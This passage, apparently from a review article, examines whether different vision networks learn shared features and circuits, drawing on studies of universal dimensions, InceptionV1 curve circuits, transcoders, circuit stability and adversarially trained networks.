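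Other comparisons found large estimated effects, but their samples were too small for a firm conclusion. One compared ten ResNet-50 networks trained without labels, some by matching different views of an image and others by tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles. The view-matching networks scored higher, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The same applies to a comparison of nine transformers trained with or without captions. The study's conclusion that no single design factor accounts for universality is reasonable, but it doesn't mean the training objective is irrelevant.

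Larger training sets did not help, since models trained on ImageNet's full set of about 21,000 categories scored no higher than those trained on the usual 1,000. The content of the images may matter more. Four AlexNet-style networks with the same objective scored 0.056 when trained on faces, 0.086 on scenes, 0.102 on OpenImages (a varied collection of photographs), and 0.106 on ImageNet. The set of faces was more than twice as large as ImageNet, so a shortage of images cannot explain the low score. Training only on faces does little to make a network develop a dimension for food.

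### Monkeys and people

If shared dimensions reflect the visual world, brains should have something like them. The researchers tested this with recordings from two macaques that had viewed the same 22,248 photographs. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. For each model, they fitted a weighted sum of the 50 dimensions to the activity at each of 298 recording sites and tested its predictions on new photographs. Models with more universal dimensions predicted the activity better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models.

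The human data consisted of almost 4.6 million judgments in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out. For these judgments, the correlation was 0.76. The researchers also split each model's dimensions into a more universal half and a less universal half. The more universal half matched people's choices 42 percent of the time and the less universal half 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The more universal half also predicted the monkeys' brain activity better.

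These results could arise because many of the less universal dimensions are noise from the factorization. Such dimensions would predict any outside data worse, whether or not brains and networks share particular features. The difference of five percentage points is also modest. Category structure alone does not explain the results, though. When the researchers adjusted for how strongly each model groups images by category, the correlation with brain activity hardly changed, from 0.74 to 0.76, and the correlation with human judgments fell from 0.76 to 0.58.

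Comparing nine models with and without additional training on human similarity judgments comes closer to an experiment. The training made the dimensions more universal in eight of them, and the average score rose from 0.203 to 0.258. It also improved predictions of the monkeys' brain activity, although it used no brain recordings. This suggests that human judgments share something with the other vision models that the nine models had partly lacked. Even so, predicting activity at a recording site from a weighted sum of 50 dimensions does not show that any neuron in the monkey detects the same thing as a neuron in the network.

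### Semantic and low-level features

The idea that concepts such as food are the most widely shared is compatible with the older expectation that networks agree mainly on low-level features, because the older expectation comes from comparing layers and the newer idea from comparing dimensions within a layer. *Zoom In* started from edge filters in the first layer, and Li and colleagues found the best matches between neurons there.

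The researchers repeated their analysis at three earlier depths, and the average score fell steadily as they moved toward the output:

| Position in the network | Average universality | Correlation between universality and semantic content |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the way through | 0.377 | 0.26 |
| Halfway | 0.349 | 0.31 |
| Nine tenths | 0.243 | 0.48 |
| Second-to-last layer | 0.196 | 0.61 |

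Early layers therefore agree more than late ones, as the older work suggests, although the researchers caution that each depth has its own reference set. At every depth, dimensions with more semantic content tend to be more universal, and this tendency grows toward the output. In the earliest layers they examined, people labeled only 3 percent of dimensions as semantic and 14 percent as mixed, so most of the agreement there must concern something other than semantic content. Comparing untrained networks at the same depths would help show how much of that early agreement comes from training.

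An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that the dimensions of a small set of networks mainly represent visual properties. This is also compatible with the new result, because each network can have many visual dimensions without sharing them with the others.

Neither result provides much evidence about the features in *Zoom In*. A curve detector responds to a small patch of an image, whereas each dimension describes a whole photograph of an everyday object. Two photographs can both contain a curve facing the same way without being similar overall. Fifty dimensions are also very few for a layer that may represent thousands of features. The researchers obtained similar rankings of the models with 10, 30 or 100 dimensions, and a fairly similar one with photographs of objects in cluttered scenes. However, they point out that their method cannot recover features in superposition.

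The semantic dimensions may depend on different features in different networks. The dimension for plants consists mostly of green photographs, and people labeled it as both semantic and visual. One network might group these photographs by color and another by leaf shape, and the dimension would look the same in both. Testing the networks on photographs of autumn leaves and green cars would show which feature each one uses, just as photographs of furless dogs and rugs distinguish a dog detector from a fur detector.

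## Whether the same circuits form

Two networks could both have curve detectors and circle detectors and still detect circles in different ways. Olah and colleagues wrote that to show two networks share a circuit, researchers would have to find analogous features across several layers of each network and then show that the same weight structure forms between those features.

The claim that different networks form the same circuits raises three questions. The first is whether they have the same *features*. The second is whether they have the same *wiring*, with corresponding features connected by corresponding weights. The third is whether they follow the same *algorithm*, computing the same intermediate results and combining them in the same way, even if different neurons carry out the steps. Small networks trained on arithmetic show most clearly how networks can match in one of these respects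 but differ in another, because mathematicians can write out the possible algorithms in full.

### Two ways to add on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. A network can compute such sums by giving each hour $a$ a place on a circle, at the angle

$$\theta_a = k \cdot a \cdot 30^\circ$$

With $k = 1$, the hours stand in their usual order. With $k = 5$, the order around the circle is 0, 5, 10, 3 and so on. Either way, the angles of 9 and 5 add up to the angle of 2. The network can then score every possible answer $c$ by

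$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

which reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer.

A network that uses $k = 1$ and one that uses $k = 5$ follow the same algorithm with different features. If a neuron in each tracks the horizontal position on its circle, the correlation between the two neurons over the twelve hours is zero, so a matching method would find nothing in common. The networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* differed in this way. They learned different representations, which for a clock correspond to different values of $k$.

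Networks can also have the same features and different algorithms. To get the cosine of a sum of angles, one network might multiply the coordinates of the two hours:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

Another network might average the two points instead. With $k = 1$, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150, so their midpoint is at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is equivalent to 60, the angle of 2. This network never multiplies two activations, and it can approximately double the angle with neurons that set negative values to zero.

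Zhong and colleagues (2023) named these methods in *The Clock and the Pizza* and found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights can determine which one it learns.

Accuracy may not distinguish the two methods. Averaging fails when two hours are opposite each other, such as 9 and 3, because their midpoint is the center of the circle, which has no direction. But if the clock has an odd number of hours, no two are exactly opposite, and averaging can give the right answer every time. A researcher could still tell the methods apart by checking whether the network is less confident about pairs of hours that are nearly opposite.

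Nobody can list the possible algorithms for recognizing a rabbit, so researchers have to work out a vision network's algorithm from its weights. They have done this most thoroughly for curve detection.

### The curve circuit of InceptionV1

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. According to *Curve Detectors*, the third convolutional layer, conv2d2, contains two early types of curve detector. *Concentric curve* neurons respond most strongly to several small curves of the same orientation, one inside another, and probably help later detectors respond to curves of different radii. *Combed edge* neurons respond to a line with several shorter lines sticking out of it at right angles.

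The next layer, mixed3a, has curve detectors much like the final ones in mixed3b, but they also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way. Cammarata and colleagues call this flaw "echoes", and the detectors in mixed3b don't have it.

A 5×5 grid of weights connects each early curve detector in mixed3a to each later one in mixed3b, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues describe three patterns in these grids:

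- If the two detectors prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc in the shape of the curve, with weights around it that are near zero or slightly negative. The later detector therefore checks each point along its curve for a smaller curve that touches it there, which they call a tangent curve.
- If the detectors prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative.
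- If the orientations differ slightly, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc that fits the early detector better.

The negative weights would explain why the echoes disappear. Suppose an early detector responds with 1.0 to its preferred curve and 0.2 to the opposite curve, and the detector for the opposite curve does the reverse. A later detector that only added inputs of its own orientation would keep the echo of 0.2. If it also subtracts the opposite detector's output, it gets $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$ for its preferred curve and $0.2 - 1.0 = -0.8$ for the opposite one, and the network sets the negative value to zero.

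The published diagrams illustrate the rotation of the weights with four curve detectors 90 degrees apart, which Olah and colleagues chose for their clean weights and even spacing. Each curve detector also has many smaller connections to other features, and the researchers do not know what all of them do. A search for the circuit in another network should therefore use all ten curve detectors in mixed3b for comparison, not just these four.

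### Looking for the curve circuit in VGG or ResNet

A researcher would first need to find a family of curve detectors in the second network, find earlier curve detectors that feed into it, and run the tests for curve detectors on both. The next step is to sort the weights by the difference $\Delta$ between the orientations that the earlier and later detectors prefer. For each difference, the researcher could average the total weight along the arc:

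$$S(\Delta) = \underset{\theta-\phi=\Delta}{\text{average}} \ \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{arc}_\theta} w_{\phi\to\theta}(i,j)$$

Here $w_{\phi\to\theta}(i,j)$ is the weight at position $(i,j)$ from an early detector with orientation $\phi$ to a later one with orientation $\theta$. Based on the circuit in InceptionV1, $S$ should be positive at 0 degrees and negative at 180. Shuffling the orientation labels of the early detectors would give a null baseline.

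Positive weights between aligned curves are weak evidence on their own that the same circuit has formed, because almost any curve detector built from smaller curves will give positive weights to those that lie along its own curve. Inhibition from the opposite orientation is more informative, because a network could lack it and either have echoes or remove them in another way. The lopsided weights for slightly rotated curves are even more informative.

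Differences in architecture complicate the comparison. VGG has only 3×3 filters, so it needs two layers to cover the area that InceptionV1 covers with one 5×5 filter. To compare them, a researcher would have to multiply the weights of VGG's two layers together, which ignores the step between them that sets negative values to zero. The weights published for InceptionV1 already involve this shortcut, because the 5×5 filter follows a layer that compresses its input. In ResNet, an early curve detector can influence a later one both directly and through the blocks in between, so a researcher would also have to add up the effects along these routes.

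A vision transformer has no fixed 5×5 grid to read, because it recalculates for each image how much information to pass between patches. Its processing steps may also be harder to separate. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, found that transformers change their representations more smoothly from layer to layer than convolutional networks do. Layers at similar relative positions were the most alike across networks, but strong differences remained. For example, classifiers, unlike the other networks, discard information about low-level image statistics in their final layers.

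Even if the two networks have similar weights, those weights may not have the same effect. Olah and colleagues point out that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Setting the negative weights between opposite curves to zero should bring the echoes back in both InceptionV1 and VGG. If it doesn't in VGG, then VGG removes the echoes by other means, and the two networks use slightly different algorithms despite their similar weights.

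*Zoom In* shows curve detectors from four networks, but curve weights only from InceptionV1. There is one indirect hint that other networks build curves from similar parts. Cammarata and colleagues found that combed edge neurons in InceptionV1 help to construct the later curve detectors and contribute to combing, the response to small perpendicular lines. Curve detectors in many other networks also show combing, so they may also have combed edge neurons among their inputs. Researchers could check this by reading the weights.

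### The circuit for high-low frequency detectors

For high-low frequency detectors, researchers have compared the weights themselves. These detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smoothness on the other, and a network could build them in at least two ways. It could take neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture in any orientation and arrange them side by side, or it could start from earlier neurons that already detect a contrast between textures in a particular direction.

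*High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that InceptionV1 mainly does the former. The strongest inputs to all the detectors fall into the same two clusters, one for high-frequency textures and one for low-frequency textures. To check this, the researchers approximated the weights by a sum of two parts. If $W_k(c,x,y)$ is the weight from earlier neuron $c$ at position $(x,y)$ to detector $k$, then

$$W_k(c,x,y) \approx h_c\,H_k(x,y) + l_c\,L_k(x,y), \qquad h_c,\ l_c \ge 0$$

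The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$ set how much each earlier neuron contributes to the two parts, and they are the same for every detector. The maps $H_k$ and $L_k$ describe each detector's spatial arrangement, and their values can be positive or negative. When the researchers visualized the two combinations of neurons, one produced a generic high-frequency image and the other a generic low-frequency image. In tests with drawn patterns, both combinations responded to frequency but little to orientation.

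The two maps turned out to be nearly mirror images in sign: where high frequency excites the detector, low frequency inhibits it. If $L_k = -H_k$, the formula simplifies to

$$W_k(c,x,y) \approx (h_c - l_c)\,H_k(x,y)$$

The network in effect subtracts coarse detail from fine detail at every point, then detects edges in the result. According to the article, the spatial weights resemble a Sobel filter, a standard edge detector.

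The researchers then applied the same method to AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each, they found one clear high-frequency part and one clear low-frequency part, again with nearly symmetric weights. This is much better evidence for shared circuits than similar feature visualizations, because networks could have the same detectors with different inputs. InceptionV1's compression of its input between these layers may itself favor two clean parts, but the researchers also found two such parts in networks without this compression.

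However, the researchers extracted the two strongest parts from each network, so they would have obtained two parts whatever the weights were. The article does not report how much of the weights these parts account for, and the researchers identified the parts in the other networks by eye. A useful baseline would be to apply the same method to other neurons in those layers and show the visualizations to people who don't know which neurons they came from.

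This result also covers only one step of the circuit in the other three networks. AlexNet's detectors take their two parts from its first layer, while InceptionV1 has two more layers to compute them. The last step seems to be the same, but the networks may compute "fine detail" and "coarse detail" differently. The stronger claim in *Zoom In* concerns features over several layers, so the result supports only part of it.

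### Transcoders

Reading weights by hand is impractical in large transformers, where features are often in superposition. A sparse autoencoder can separate the features at one point in the network but does not show how the network computes them. Researchers therefore use a related tool, the *transcoder*.

Each layer of a vision transformer has an attention block, which moves information between patches, and an *MLP block* (short for multilayer perceptron), which processes each patch on its own. Both add their output to the patch's list of numbers. A transcoder imitates the MLP block. It takes the block's input $x$, turns it into a few active entries of a large dictionary, and uses these to predict the block's output $y$:

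$$z = \phi(xE), \qquad \hat y = zW$$

where $E$ and $W$ are learned weights and $\phi$ sets most entries to zero. An autoencoder would instead use the entries to rebuild the activations it started from.

Each entry is therefore a small step of computation. For example, an entry might become active when the input contains wheels and windows, and add the direction for "car" to the output. Its column of $E$ shows what it detects, and its row of $W$ shows what it adds to the output. Multiplying the row of one entry by the column of an entry in a later layer gives the strength of the connection between them, like a weight between two neurons.

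A *cross-layer transcoder* lets the entries of one layer contribute to the outputs of all later MLP blocks too. If $z_i$ holds the active entries of layer $i$, it predicts the output of layer $j$ as

$$\hat y_j = \sum_{i \le j} z_i\,W^{i\to j}$$

When each layer has its own transcoder, a feature that persists through six layers can appear as six entries, which makes a circuit look more complicated than it is. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the feature with a single entry.

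In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on two versions of CLIP's vision transformer. Averaged over layers, the transcoders explained 85 to 95 percent of the variance in the MLP outputs, depending on the version, the images and how $\phi$ selected entries. The middle layers were the hardest to imitate. In one version, the best type of transcoder explained about 86 percent of the variance around layers 7 to 9, compared with at least 96 percent in the first and last layers.

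They also replaced the MLP blocks with the transcoders, so each layer's errors carried over to the next. CLIP's accuracy held up when they did this in later layers, or in all layers but only for the *class token*, an extra list of numbers that gathers information about the whole image. The final representation depended on a few layers, since keeping the contributions of the top 4 of 12 recovered the original accuracy. These are good results, but comparing circuits also requires the transcoders to compute the output in the same way as the network.

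A cross-layer transcoder may not show the circuit a network actually uses. A critique cited in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) argues that these transcoders are "incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits." Shortcuts are one way this could happen. Suppose a network detects curves in one layer and combines them into a circle in the next. If the first layer's input already reveals the circle, a single transcoder entry there can predict both layers' outputs. This takes one active entry instead of two, so a method that rewards sparsity will favor it, and the recovered circuit will omit the step from curves to circle. A second network that recognizes circles in one step could then appear to have the same circuit.

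Transcoders also leave some of the output unexplained. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a separate transcoder for each layer and includes each transcoder's error as a node in the circuit. This at least shows how much of a result depends on computation the transcoders missed. Two networks could have all the same features in their circuits and still differ in what their error nodes contain.

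### Shared circuits in pairs of large vision models

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, by Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, is the most direct comparison of circuits in current vision models. They ask how much computation two models share when both correctly label an image "rabbit." Thasarathan and colleagues had earlier trained the universal sparse autoencoder on one layer of each of several models. The new method, *Universal Circuits*, extends cross-layer transcoders to span models as well as layers, so that two models share one set of features over many layers.

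For each class, the researchers prune each model's circuit and then take the features that remain in both, typically a few hundred per pair of models. These shared features alone achieve 89 to 98 percent of the full circuit's classification accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features are universal, meaning both models represent them, but remain in only one model's circuit. Thasarathan and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the models weight the concepts they share.

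The second finding shows why the questions about features and circuits need separate answers. Both models might represent whiskers, for example, but one might rely on them to recognize a rabbit while the other relies on the ears. A catalogue of circuits would have to record this difference, which a catalogue of features would miss because it would list whiskers for both.

The percentages are relative to the full circuit, which is itself an approximation of the model. If a full circuit classified 80 percent of images correctly, a shared part with 90 percent of that accuracy would classify 72 percent correctly. The abstract that reports these results doesn't include a baseline, so it is unclear how well a few hundred features chosen in another way would do. It also doesn't name the models, so it is unclear how different the models in each pair are. Two transformers with similar training would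 be a much easier case than a transformer and a convolutional network.

The percentages also measure only which features the two circuits share, not how those features are connected. Two models could each need the same 300 features but combine them with different weights. Because the method learns features for both models jointly, it may also favor shared features over features specific to one model, as the universal autoencoder does. Applying the method to one trained and one untrained model, then counting the shared features that remain after pruning, could provide a null baseline.

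Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model. This is stronger evidence, because the transfer should fail if the shared features mean different things in the two models. But the transfer does not require every layer to match. If two models share final-layer features, a combination such as "long ears plus fur plus whiskers" could work in both, even if they detect long ears in different ways. To test the earlier steps, researchers could copy a shared feature's activation from a middle layer of one model into the other and check whether the same later features respond.

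The reported figures support the claim that, in the pairs studied, features common to both models are enough to produce most of the circuits' accuracy. Their conclusion that large vision models use "shared multi-layer algorithms" goes further than this evidence.

### Whether the difference lies in the networks or in the method

Researchers have compared circuits more often in language models, with mixed results. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights compare numbers. In Qwen models, a few *attention heads* (the units that move information between words) write the relevant signal, and this structure is consistent across sizes. In other model families, the information emerges much earlier and is spread over many components. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that similar behavior does not imply a universal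 mechanism.

Before accepting such a difference, we need to know how much circuits vary when the network stays the same. Many methods for finding circuits start with all the connections between a network's components and remove those that make little difference to the output. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to vision transformers. To find the circuit for zebras, they take a photograph of a zebra and a copy in which software has replaced the animal with plausible background. They replace the signal along one connection with the one from the copy. If the evidence for "zebra" hardly changes, they remove the connection and go on to the next.

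The remaining connections $E_C$ are a *faithful* circuit if the network performs nearly as well with them as with all its connections $E$:

$$M(E) - M(E_C) \le \epsilon$$

where $M$ measures performance and $\epsilon$ is the loss that researchers are willing to accept. Many different sets of connections can pass this test. Żukowska and colleagues report faithful circuits up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods, so the size of a circuit depends heavily on how researchers look for it.

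Redundancy can make circuits differ even when the method stays the same. Suppose a network has ten connections it needs and ten pairs in which either connection is enough. Every minimal circuit then has 20 connections. If chance determines which connection in each pair is kept, two searches will share 15 connections on average, out of 25 that appear in at least one of them. The overlap is 60 percent, although both circuits come from the same network.

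*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of variation in five Pythia language models. The models had to copy a token (a word or part of a word) from earlier in a sequence. For example, if "A B C D" is followed later by "A B C", the right continuation is "D". The researchers used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They ran the circuit search three times for each model and condition, which produced 75 circuits.

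The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one frequency band also helped with the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked, which suggests that the models process rare and common tokens in the same way. Even repeated searches within one band produced different circuits that had the same function.

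Bayat Makou and colleagues included a positive control to check that their method could detect different circuits. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, direct tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the method correctly found circuits that differed in both structure and function. This makes their negative result for token frequency credible, though it covers connections between whole components and not between the features inside them.

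They also found that the way researchers score a circuit can hide such differences. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. This raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Likewise, if a test of the shared features in *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* keeps each feature together with all its connections, high accuracy is weak evidence that the two models connect those features in the same way.

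The results for number comparison are harder to attribute to arbitrary choices between redundant connections, because such choices would not obviously make information emerge earlier in one family of models than in another. The difference between Qwen and the other families may well be real, although repeated searches in each model would strengthen the case. The agreement within the Qwen family is limited evidence for universality, since models from one developer tend to have similar designs and training data.

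For vision, researchers could begin the same kind of check by extracting one network's rabbit circuit several times, with different photographs and transcoder seeds, and measuring how much the results overlap. That overlap is the stability ceiling for a comparison with a second network. If the overlap between the two networks fell far below the ceiling, researchers would still need to test whether the connections found in one search do the job of those found in the other before concluding that the mechanisms differ.

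## Why features might recur, and whether the reasons generalize

Nobody can examine every vision network, so a catalogue of features is only useful if there is a reason to expect its entries in networks that nobody has looked at yet. The usual reason is an argument with three premises:

1. Photographs of the natural world have stable statistics. For example, neighboring pixels usually have similar brightness, and the exceptions tend to line up along edges.
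2. Given these statistics, some features are efficient for many different tasks.
3. Training finds efficient features.

If all three are true, separately trained networks should learn many of the same features. The argument doesn't cover networks trained on images with different statistics, such as X-rays.

### Edge filters and sparse coding

The argument works best for the Gabor filters in the first layer. Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 that similar filters emerge from natural images without any labels. They described each small image patch $I$ as a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ from a dictionary, and searched for the patterns that minimize

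$$E = \Big\|I - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i S(a_i)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, for instance with $S(a) = |a|$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. This is *sparse coding*, and sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty later applied the same idea to a network's activations instead of to pixels. The procedure alternates between finding the best weights $a_i$ for each patch and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The patterns have to keep a fixed length, because otherwise shrinking the weights and enlarging the patterns would avoid the penalty.

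A row of eight pixels is enough to show why this produces edges. Compare a dictionary of single bright pixels with a dictionary of steps, each of which is dark up to some pixel and evenly bright from there on. Both can rebuild any row exactly, so only the penalty differs. With every pattern scaled to length 1, the sums of $|a_i|$ are:

| Row of pixels | Single-pixel dictionary | Step dictionary |
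|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 | 5 | 2.24 |
| 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 | 4.24 |

Steps describe the first row more compactly, while single pixels work better for the second. Natural photographs contain many more steps in brightness than isolated dots, so the procedure favors steps. In two dimensions, a step is an edge with an orientation. Short edges are more useful than long ones because they can be combined into many different outlines. The procedure therefore produces small, oriented patterns that resemble Gabor filters and the preferred stimuli of many neurons in the visual cortex. If the images consisted of scattered dots, the same objective would favor dots.

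Bosch and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of universality, accept this explanation for why humans, mice and various computational models all have oriented edge detectors. But networks that learn from labels develop similar filters without being trained to reconstruct their input or keep their activity low. This supports the second premise, because the filters evidently serve more than one purpose.

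Even here, the argument predicts that networks will share a family of edge filters, but not that each filter will have an exact counterpart in another network. As with curve detectors in two dictionaries, different sets of orientations can cover the circle equally well.

### Why the argument weakens in later layers

The first layer of every network receives pixels, but the fifth layer receives the fourth layer's output, which can differ between networks. If the fourth layers of two networks discard different information, the fifth layers can't compute all the same features.

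Later layers can also learn more alternative features. If a network can recognize a dog from any five of ten cues, such as its ears, tail and fur, there are 252 possible sets of five. Two networks that each learn a random set will share only 2.5 cues on average. Edges are harder to replace because so many later features depend on outlines.

A defender of universality could reply that harder tasks can be solved in fewer ways. If a network must also distinguish similar breeds and needs nine of the ten cues, any two networks will share at least eight. Chen and Bonner (2025) similarly suggest in *Universal dimensions of visual representation* that the best strategy for difficult tasks may be to represent what generates an image, such as objects, materials and lighting. They also consider it an open question whether efficient coding, the theory behind the edge filters, extends to a deep hierarchy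 of layers.

The third premise is doubtful at any depth. Training improves a network step by step from a random starting point, and it can stop at a solution that works but isn't the most efficient. Bosch and colleagues point out that most classically trained vision networks rely heavily on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. Both can recognize objects, so usefulness alone doesn't determine which features form.

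Chen and Bonner measured how much agreement remains in later layers. They described each layer by its *principal components*, directions at right angles to one another that are ordered by how much of the layer's variation they capture. They then tried to predict each component $d$ from the activations of every other network:

$$\mathrm{Universality}_d = \mathrm{median}\,(r_{d,1},\ r_{d,2},\ \dots,\ r_{d,m})$$

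Here $r_{d,m}$ is the correlation between the component's actual values and the best prediction from a weighted sum of network $m$'s activations, tested on images that were not used to fit the weights. They did this for four sets of networks:

| What differs within the set | Networks | Components examined |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 36,596 |
| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers | 149,743 |
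| Training task | 9 ResNet-50 networks | 43,132 |
| Random seed, without training | 20 ResNet-18 networks | 9,413 |

In all three sets of trained networks, most components were specific to one network, and a small minority could be predicted from nearly all the other networks. Chen and Bonner suggest that some of the specific components may be left over from the random starting weights, which would mean that training does not replace everything inefficient. The universal components appeared at every depth they examined. Near the output of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs by content, such as people, animals, food and sports. Image similarity on these components had a correlation of 0.37 with caption similarity, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal.

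This is evidence that features other than edges also recur. The test is lenient, because a weighted sum over all the sampled layers of a network can reproduce a component that none of its neurons or features represents. But Chen and Bonner found a similar pattern when they matched components one to one. The method also discards the position of each response, so the components describe whole images and provide little evidence about small features such as curve detectors.

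### Shared images, designs and training methods

Networks may also share features because the people who built them made similar choices. Bosch and colleagues argue that nearly all the networks in these comparisons are products of a human-centered world. People took the photographs and named the categories, and the architectures borrow ideas from the visual cortex. The networks might therefore share features because they are a narrow sample of possible networks.

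Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one condition at a time:

| Possible cause of a recurring feature | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular dataset, such as ImageNet | Replace it with other natural photographs | The feature disappears |
| The statistics of natural images | Replace photographs with images that have few edges or different textures | The feature disappears, although it survived a change of photographs |
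| Convolution or another design choice | Train a network without it on the same images | The feature disappears |
| The objective | Train the same network on the same images for another task | The feature disappears |
| Gradient descent, the usual training method | Use a different kind of learning rule | The feature disappears |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. If the efficiency argument is right, networks trained on holiday snapshots instead of ImageNet should still learn edge filters, but networks trained on images of scattered dots should not. Most researchers who change the dataset have switched from one collection of photographs to another, as Olah and colleagues did with Places365.

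Chen and Bonner made a preliminary comparison of networks with the same architecture and task but different training images: single objects, complex scenes, faces or places. These networks still had a subset of strongly shared components. But in the study of 162 models, a network trained on faces had a very low average universality score. The two results can both be right, because a few strongly shared components hardly raise an average over many components.

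*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) describes a smaller change of data. The researchers trained the same ResNet-18 design on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and compared the networks' *invariances*, the changes to an image that leave a layer's response the same. The networks shared more invariances in their early layers than in their late ones. This would be expected if early features depend mostly on the statistics of photographs and late features on the categories, but the two datasets are too similar to test what happens when the statistics change.

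The design of a network also matters. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compares 69 architectures by how well small image changes that fool one network also fool another. Changing the architecture affected this similarity more than changing the random seed, learning rate or weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small). Comparing only networks of one design therefore overstates how much networks in general agree. Researchers have found some regularities, such as the recurring shapes of depthwise filters, only in networks with a particular kind of layer.

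But convolution can't explain all of the agreement. Universal components still appeared across Chen and Bonner's 19 architectures, which included vision transformers as well as MLP-Mixers, a type of network that processes patches without attention or ordinary convolutional layers. Untrained networks also agreed with one another, as in the study of 162 models, but their universal components mostly reflected simple properties such as broad gradients of brightness and were almost unrelated to what the captions described.

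The training method is the least tested of the rival explanations. Changing the learning rate or weight decay still leaves a network trained by gradient descent, as practically every network in this literature was. A better test would be to train one architecture on the same images with a learning rule that doesn't send error signals backward through the layers. Features probably recur for more than one reason, which would fit the finding from the 162 models that no single design factor accounts for universality.

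### Networks trained to resist small changes

If many sets of features are good enough for a task, then making the task stricter should rule some of them out and leave networks more alike. *Adversarial training* is a way to test this. Ordinary training reduces a network's error on photographs. Adversarial training reduces its error on the most damaging small change to each photograph:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

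Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a photograph with label $y$, $\delta$ is the change to the photograph's pixels, and $L$ is the error. The size of the change is limited by $\epsilon$, and $\epsilon = 0$ gives ordinary training. Networks trained with $\epsilon > 0$ are called *robust*.

In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones and colleagues claimed that robust networks "tend toward a universal set of representations, regardless of architecture." They used CKA to compare convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, both on ordinary photographs and on *inverted images*, such as an image of a toucan altered until a network responds to it as a cat. Jones adds in a summary, *a better index of similarity*, that as an architecture became more robust, it became more similar to every other architecture, however robust the other was.

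Klabunde and colleagues re-examined the claim in October 2025. They compared seven convolutional architectures on ImageNet, with $\epsilon$ ranging from 0 to 3, and also trained networks on a 100-category subset and on CIFAR-10. They added three similarity measures to CKA and checked how often two networks gave the same answer.

The measures generally agreed with one another, so the greater similarity of robust networks on ImageNet is not an artifact of CKA. However, the trend on ordinary images mostly disappeared with the smaller datasets. The networks' answers also went against the claim, since robust networks gave the same answers on ordinary photographs less often than standard ones did.

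This drop in agreement is hard to interpret because robust training also lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, from 75.8 percent at $\epsilon = 0$ to 62.8 percent at $\epsilon = 3$. Two networks that are each right 75.8 percent of the time must agree on at least 51.6 percent of images, since their correct answers have to overlap. At 62.8 percent accuracy, the minimum is only 25.6 percent. Klabunde and colleagues showed that the differences in accuracy did not force agreement to fall. They also report that agreement rose relative to the possible range, although they consider the bottom of that range unrealistic. The drop in agreement is therefore good evidence that robust networks don't behave identically, but weak evidence that their features diverge.

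Klabunde and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the final layer, which turns features into category scores. They replaced this layer in each of the most robust networks and trained only the new layer for 30 epochs (passes through the training images). The new classifiers were less accurate than the originals, which would normally lower agreement, but they agreed more often than the original classifiers of either robust or standard networks. Pairs that included a ResNet-18 were the exception. Two robust networks can therefore have similar representations near the output but use them differently. Similarly, two large vision models can share features but weight them differently when they recognize a rabbit.

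More robust networks had more similar representations of inverted images on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also led even ResNets and VGGs to share many invariances. These results suggest that robust networks rely on more of the same image properties, even where their representations of ordinary photographs are no more similar.

This supports the idea that stricter demands reduce the number of workable feature sets. But it doesn't show that natural images alone lead networks to the same features, because researchers chose to impose the added demand on all the networks. Bosch and colleagues would predict the same outcome, since they hold that systems become alike under the same constraints. The robust networks also classified ordinary photographs less accurately, so a catalogue based on them might leave out features that are useful to standard networks.

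### The human visual cortex

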